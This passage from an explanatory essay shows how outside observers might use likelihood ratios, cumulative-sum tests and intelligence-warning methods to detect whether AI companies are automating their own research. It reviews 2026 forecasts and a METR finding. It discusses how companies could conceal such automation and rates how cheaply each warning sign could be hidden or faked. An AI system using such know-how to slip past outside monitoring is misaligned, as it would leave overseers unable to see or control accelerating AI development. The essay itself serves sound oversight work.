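| 30% | 82% | 66% |

Two observers can therefore agree on every sign and still disagree about whether to act. They should state their starting estimates separately, so that others can see where the disagreement comes from.

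### When a second sign weakens the case

When two signs share a cause, seeing the second can lower the estimate that a company is automating its research. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of running short of money in any six months, whether or not it is automating its research. If it runs short, it has an 80% chance of cutting service and, separately, an 80% chance of slowing its hiring. If it has enough money, the chance of each is 10% without automation and 25% with it.

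| What the observer knows | Probability with automation | Probability without | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company cut service | 41.5% | 31% | 1.34 |
| It cut service and slowed hiring | 23.6% | 19.9% | 1.18 |
| It did both, given that it has enough money | 6.25% | 1% | 6.25 |

The correct ratio for the two signs together is 1.18. This is lower than the 1.34 for the service cut alone, and well below the 1.79 that comes from multiplying 1.34 by itself. The ratio is low because a company showing both signs is probably short of money, which is not evidence of automation. If the company's accounts show that it has plenty of money, the two signs become strong evidence of automation. An observer who has found two signs may therefore learn more by checking for an ordinary cause than by looking for a third sign.

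Nobody has the data to estimate these probabilities for real companies. A rough substitute is to group the signs by their most likely shared cause and count only the strongest sign in each group.

### Signs that don't appear

A missing sign also has a likelihood ratio:

ratio when a sign is absent = (1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

Suppose an observer sees no lasting cut in service while token counts are flat or falling, no drop in job adverts for research engineers, and no steeper trend in a company's released models. The rates guessed earlier give likelihood ratios of 0.89, 0.83 and 0.53 for these three observations. Their product is about 0.4, which lowers an estimate of 10% to about 4%.

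That is probably too reassuring, because concealment could remove all three signs at once. Suppose the guessed rates hold only for companies that hide nothing, and half of all companies automating their research hide it so well that they look like any other company. The combined ratio is then the average of 1 and 0.4, or 0.7, and the estimate falls only to 7%. However many signs are missing, in this case the ratio can't fall below 0.5, or the estimate below about 5%.

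A sign should count as absent only if somebody looked for it and would have seen it had it been there. If nobody counts a company's job adverts, the observer should leave them out of the estimate, which is the same as giving them a likelihood ratio of 1. The same applies to a sign that would not have appeared yet. If papers describe work from nine months ago, a normal number of papers this month is almost no evidence about what the company did last month.

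### Deciding when a change is real

Some signs are numbers that change every month, and the observer needs a rule for when a fall is more than chance. The cumulative-sum test, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for use in industrial inspection, keeps a running score:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + ln(probability of this month's count after a change ÷ its probability before))

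Each month's count raises the score if it fits a changed rate better than the old one, and lowers it otherwise. The observer raises the alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold. The score can't fall below zero, so years of normal months can't push it low enough to delay a later alarm.

Suppose a developer publishes an average of 20 papers a month on training methods, and the average falls to 14. If papers appear independently of one another, a month with *n* papers adds 6 − 0.357*n* to the score, so the score rises in any month with fewer than 17. After the fall, the average month adds

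14 × ln(14 ÷ 20) + 20 − 14 ≈ 1.0

The unit of evidence is the nat, a measure of information based on natural logarithms. One nat of evidence that the publication rate has fallen multiplies the odds of a fall by about 2.7.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer wait. With a threshold of *h*, false alarms are on average at least e^*h* months apart, so a threshold of 4.6 gives at most about one every 100 months. The expected delay is roughly the threshold divided by the information gained each month, or 4.6 ÷ 1.0 = 4.6 months. The table shows one possible run, in which the rate falls at the start of month 3.

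| Month | Papers | Added to score | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19 | −0.78 | 0 |
| 2 | 22 | −1.85 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 13 | 1.36 | 2.01 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.29 | 2.31 |
| 6 | 12 | 1.72 | 4.03 |
| 7 | 14 | 1.01 | 5.03, alarm |

The publication lag adds to that delay. If each paper appears nine months after the research, the alarm comes 13 to 14 months after the company stopped writing up its methods. In Forethought's slow case, software efficiency would have doubled five times by then and be close to doubling a sixth time.

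Small changes take far longer to detect. If the average fell only from 20 papers a month to 18, each month would provide about 0.1 nats and the expected delay would be 44 months. Papers also tend to appear in bunches around conference deadlines. If that doubled the variance of the monthly count, each month would provide about half as much information. Detecting the larger drop with the same protection from false alarms would then take about nine months instead of 4.6.

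Watching more numbers brings more false alarms. An observer who follows four monthly counts at each of five developers runs 20 tests, so a threshold of 4.6 could produce a false alarm somewhere every five months. Raising the threshold to 7.6 brings the rate back to one false alarm in 100 months, but lengthens the expected delay in the example to 7.6 months.

An alarm shows only that the number of papers has fallen, not why. Even a real fall has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. The test helps the observer avoid treating a bad month as a sign, but it doesn't make a real fall stronger evidence.

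### How intelligence services use lists of indicators

Intelligence services have long faced a similar problem in warning of military attacks. The standard text began as a classified handbook, written in the early 1970s by Cynthia Grabo, who worked on warning in US intelligence for about thirty years. A shorter public edition, *Anticipating Surprise*, appeared in 2002. Grabo distinguishes an indicator, a step an adversary would be expected to take before attacking, from an indication, evidence that the adversary is taking it. Analysts list the indicators before a crisis, when they have time to think about what an attack would require. Grabo believed that warning requires someone to judge what the facts mean together, usually while other explanations are still possible, and that compiling them is not enough.

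Combining weak signs helped US officials foresee Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In December 2021, they estimated that Russia could soon have up to 175,000 troops near the border. The troops alone could have meant an exercise or a bluff, and a large build-up that spring had ended without an invasion. In late January, US officials told Reuters that Russia had also moved blood supplies towards the border. An army that is bluffing has little need for blood, which keeps for only a few weeks. The United States also had secret intelligence about Russia's plans, so its warnings didn't rest on these signs alone. French intelligence knew about the build-up too, but it gave too much weight to its starting estimate that an invasion was unlikely because it would do Russia too much harm.

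Israel made a similar mistake in October 1973. Its military intelligence saw Egyptian and Syrian forces massing but considered war unlikely until hours before they attacked. It believed that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria wouldn't attack without Egypt. Egypt held frequent exercises, so most of what analysts saw had an innocent explanation. Israel had also raised its readiness that spring, at considerable expense, and no attack had come. In the last two days before the war, the Soviet Union flew its advisers' families out of both countries, which was much harder to explain as part of an exercise. But even a sign with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises a 1% estimate only to 17%.

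Writing the list in advance also works well for AI companies. An observer who writes down what would count as a sign, and how much it would count for, can't easily adjust the standard later to fit what she already believes. Toner and colleagues offer a starting point, marking three of their fourteen indicators as especially valuable and especially feasible to collect now: the length of tasks that AI can complete, measurements of research progress, and researchers' own impressions. They also order research skills from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy. How long AI takes to master each skill may give some idea of when it will master strategy, much as an army's early preparations help an analyst estimate when it will be ready.

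It is harder to find an equivalent of the blood supplies, meaning a step that automation requires and that a company would rarely take for any other reason. An invasion requires moving many people and supplies, but a software-only loop can run on the chips a company already has. The closest equivalent is probably a large rise in the share of experiments that agents start, which only the company can see. An invasion also begins on a particular day, after which everyone knows whether the warning was right. Automation is gradual, so analysts may never learn as clearly which of their warnings were false alarms.

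Companies can be easier to observe than hostile armies because they sometimes let evaluators in. For foreign companies that don't, Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies consider gathering intelligence on how far those companies have automated their research.

### What outsiders expected in 2026

Several forecasters published their interpretations of the public evidence before METR published its finding in November 2026, so their work can be checked against it. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. By that measure, progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, but without any very large jumps.

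Forecasts in early 2026 varied widely. In METR's *Notes*, a simple model by Thomas Kwa from February predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project expected faster progress. They forecast when AI would reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the time horizon seemed to be doubling every four months instead of every five and a half.

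The writer Benjamin Todd came closest to combining several outward signs in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He looked at benchmarks, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing.

| Evidence | What Todd found | Ordinary explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarks | Six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index, roughly on trend on the public one | Chance, or an unusually large training run |
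| Revenue of leading developers | Growth of 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and 8-fold at an annual rate in early 2026 | Anthropic, which grew fastest, had become a larger part of the total |
| Researchers' productivity | Probably 1.6 times as high, not the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported | None needed, since the gain was too small to explain the jump |
| Rental price of chips | Up 30% in four months, after falling about 30% a year | Demand for coding agents |

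Some of this evidence overlapped. Demand for Anthropic's coding agents could have raised both its revenue and the price of chips. A reader also pointed out that the two benchmark results came from the same Anthropic scores, with one result converted to the public scale, so they weren't separate measurements of Mythos Preview.

Todd concluded that it was too early to tell. He estimated that a 1.6-fold gain in researchers' productivity would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, and he thought the most plausible explanations for the jump were chance or extra training compute. He also listed what to watch over the next three months, including whether the next one or two big releases were above trend and whether Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its faster rate. Revenue kept growing fast, and later releases supported a steeper trend.

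*Automating AI Research*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, also relies mainly on public information but reaches a more dramatic conclusion. It gives a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement. Clark combines many benchmarks into what he calls a mosaic. On SWE-Bench, a test of real software problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce the results of research papers, it rose from about 21.5% to 95.5% in little over a year. On a third test, which involves fine-tuning small language models, AI scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for human researchers.

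Clark accepts that each benchmark has flaws but trusts the overall trend. Combining benchmarks reduces errors that differ between them, but not flaws they all share. Most of these benchmarks test work that can be scored clearly, unlike choosing a research direction. Their scores also rise together whenever a better general model comes out, so ten rising scores are much weaker evidence than ten independent signs.

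### What METR found, and how forecasts changed

METR found in November that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, and its estimates imply that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The AI Futures Project was also surprised. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress at least 1.7-fold by November.

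The outsiders may have been right about the spring. In a later calculation, the AI Futures Project assumed that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, the same figure Todd had reached. If that is right, the factor grew from 1.2 to 1.7 in about six months, and Todd's estimate was correct but went out of date before anyone could check it.

Company disclosures were a better guide than the outward signs. Mowshowitz notes that about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. He was surprised that so many people, including METR staff, had not expected the result, since people with inside information had been warning about rapid progress for some time. An outsider who had heavily discounted those warnings as hype would have been further from METR's figure than one who had believed them.

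The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that, unless developers deliberately slow down, 2027 will probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. The group now also sees a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

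They used several methods, including a direct application of Bayes' rule. They kept only the futures in their existing model in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 made the date later, because the speed-up typically grew faster in those futures than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

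The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it seems, because much of the evidence comes from one company. The methods rely heavily on METR's report, Anthropic's automation figures or Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity.

The filtering also assumes the 1.7 figure is correct, although METR would not be surprised if the overall acceleration were only 1.3. Suppose METR was five times as likely to publish such a result if AI's true effect was at least 1.7 as if it was smaller. A starting estimate of 4% would then rise only to 17%. For the estimate to reach 80%, the result would have to be 96 times as likely. Anyone confident in the 1.7 must either trust METR's measurement a great deal or think the 4% was much too low. Lifland and colleagues at least partly took the second view and began looking for errors in their model.

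Tadepalli (2026) thinks in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people are changing their forecasts too quickly. He first largely endorsed METR's findings but later became less comfortable with them. He thinks extra computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. He also argues that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research, not about whether an automated researcher would soon lead to AI that beats experts at everything. People who doubt that second step often expect a shortage of data from outside AI research, which METR's report doesn't address.

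In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought treats METR's report as strong evidence that full automation is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on fixed hardware. The same finding can have a high likelihood ratio for one question and a much lower one for another, so an observer needs a separate calculation for each.

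### Applying the odds to Anthropic

The observer can also test the guessed rates on Anthropic as it looked from outside on November 10, the day it told investors it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. She again starts with a 10% probability of full automation. She has no count of Anthropic's research-engineer adverts, so she leaves that sign out.

| Sign | Seen? | Likelihood ratio |
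| --- | --- | --- |
| Lasting service cut with flat or falling tokens | No | 0.89 |
| Total headcount stops growing | No | 0.94 |
| Large capital raise or chip order | Yes | 1.06 |
| Released models follow a steeper trend | Yes | 2.4 |
| Filing states that AI has greatly accelerated research | Yes | 3 |

Multiplying all five ratios gives 6.4 and raises the estimate to 42%. But Anthropic based its statement largely on its overall rate of progress, which the steeper trend also measures. Counting only the stronger of those two signs gives a ratio of 2.7 and an estimate of 23%. As far as outsiders know, people were still choosing the direction of Anthropic's research, so 23% is the better answer. However, one case can't validate the guesses, especially since some of them already took Anthropic's history into account.

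Another problem is that the observer considers only two possibilities, full automation or none, when Anthropic was somewhere in between. Suppose she starts with three possibilities and looks only at the steeper trend.

| State of the company's research | Starting estimate | Chance of a steeper trend | Estimate after seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI makes little difference to the pace | 50% | 10% | 17% |
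| AI speeds up research under human direction | 40% | 45% | 62% |
| AI runs whole research cycles | 10% | 60% | 21% |

The observer now correctly concludes that AI is probably speeding up the research while people direct it. The steeper trend is strong evidence against the first possibility, with a ratio of 4.5 or 6, but it barely distinguishes between the other two, where the ratio is 1.33. To tell those apart, she would need to know who decides what to work on, and few outward signs give evidence about that.

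### Ranking the signs

A high likelihood ratio is of little use if the sign hardly ever appears. The average amount by which checking for a sign moves an estimate, up or down, is

2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

where *p* is the starting estimate. For an observer who starts at 10%, checking for a steeper trend in released models moves the estimate by 6.3 percentage points on average. Checking for a lasting service cut moves it by only 1.8 points, although that sign has the higher likelihood ratio.

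The table ranks the signs by the gap between their two rates, with the faster sign first where gaps are equal. All the rates and costs are judgements, because no data exist for them. Some lags are also judgements and are marked as such, while the rest come from filing rules or documented cases.

| Sign | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Lag | Cost of faking or hiding it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
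| Released models follow a steeper trend | 60% | 25% | A year or more (judgement) | Very high to fake, low to hide |
| Filing states that AI has greatly accelerated research | 45% | 15% | 13 months at Anthropic | High to fake, low to hide |
| Publication reveals a much stronger internal model | 40% | 25% | 3 days from proof to announcement at OpenAI | Very high to fake, almost none to hide |
| Regular figures on automation stop | 25% | 10% | 3 months (judgement) | Almost none |
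| Research-engineer adverts fall by half | 25% | 10% | 3 months (judgement) | Low |
| Flatter daily power cycle, site with one main user | 30% | 15% | 3 months (judgement) | Moderate |
| One released model jumps ahead | 30% | 15% | 6 months or more (judgement) | Very high to fake, low to hide |
| Any noticeable service cut | 60% | 50% | Within a day for response speed | High in chips |
| More adverts for power, chips, security or oversight | 50% | 40% | 3 months (judgement) | Low |
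| Lasting service cut with flat or falling tokens | 15% | 5% | 3 to 4 months (judgement) | High in chips |
| AI-written code rises in public repositories | 70% | 60% | About 4 months for a careful study | Low |
| Company stops releasing its best models | 35% | 25% | 6 months or more (judgement) | Low |
| Compute spending outgrows revenue without a price explanation | 25% | 15% | About 7 months under filing deadlines | Very high |
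| Large capital raise or chip order | 90% | 85% | 4 business days if a filing is required | Very high |
| Releases become more frequent | 40% | 35% | 6 months (judgement) | Low |
| Total headcount stops growing | 15% | 10% | Up to a year or more for official figures | Low |
| Papers on training methods fall by half | 30% | 25% | 15 months (judgement) | Almost none |
| Flatter daily power cycle, shared cloud site | 12% | 10% | 3 months (judgement) | Moderate |
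| More activity in satellite images | 10% | 10% | 80 days from image to estimate at Horinger | Moderate |
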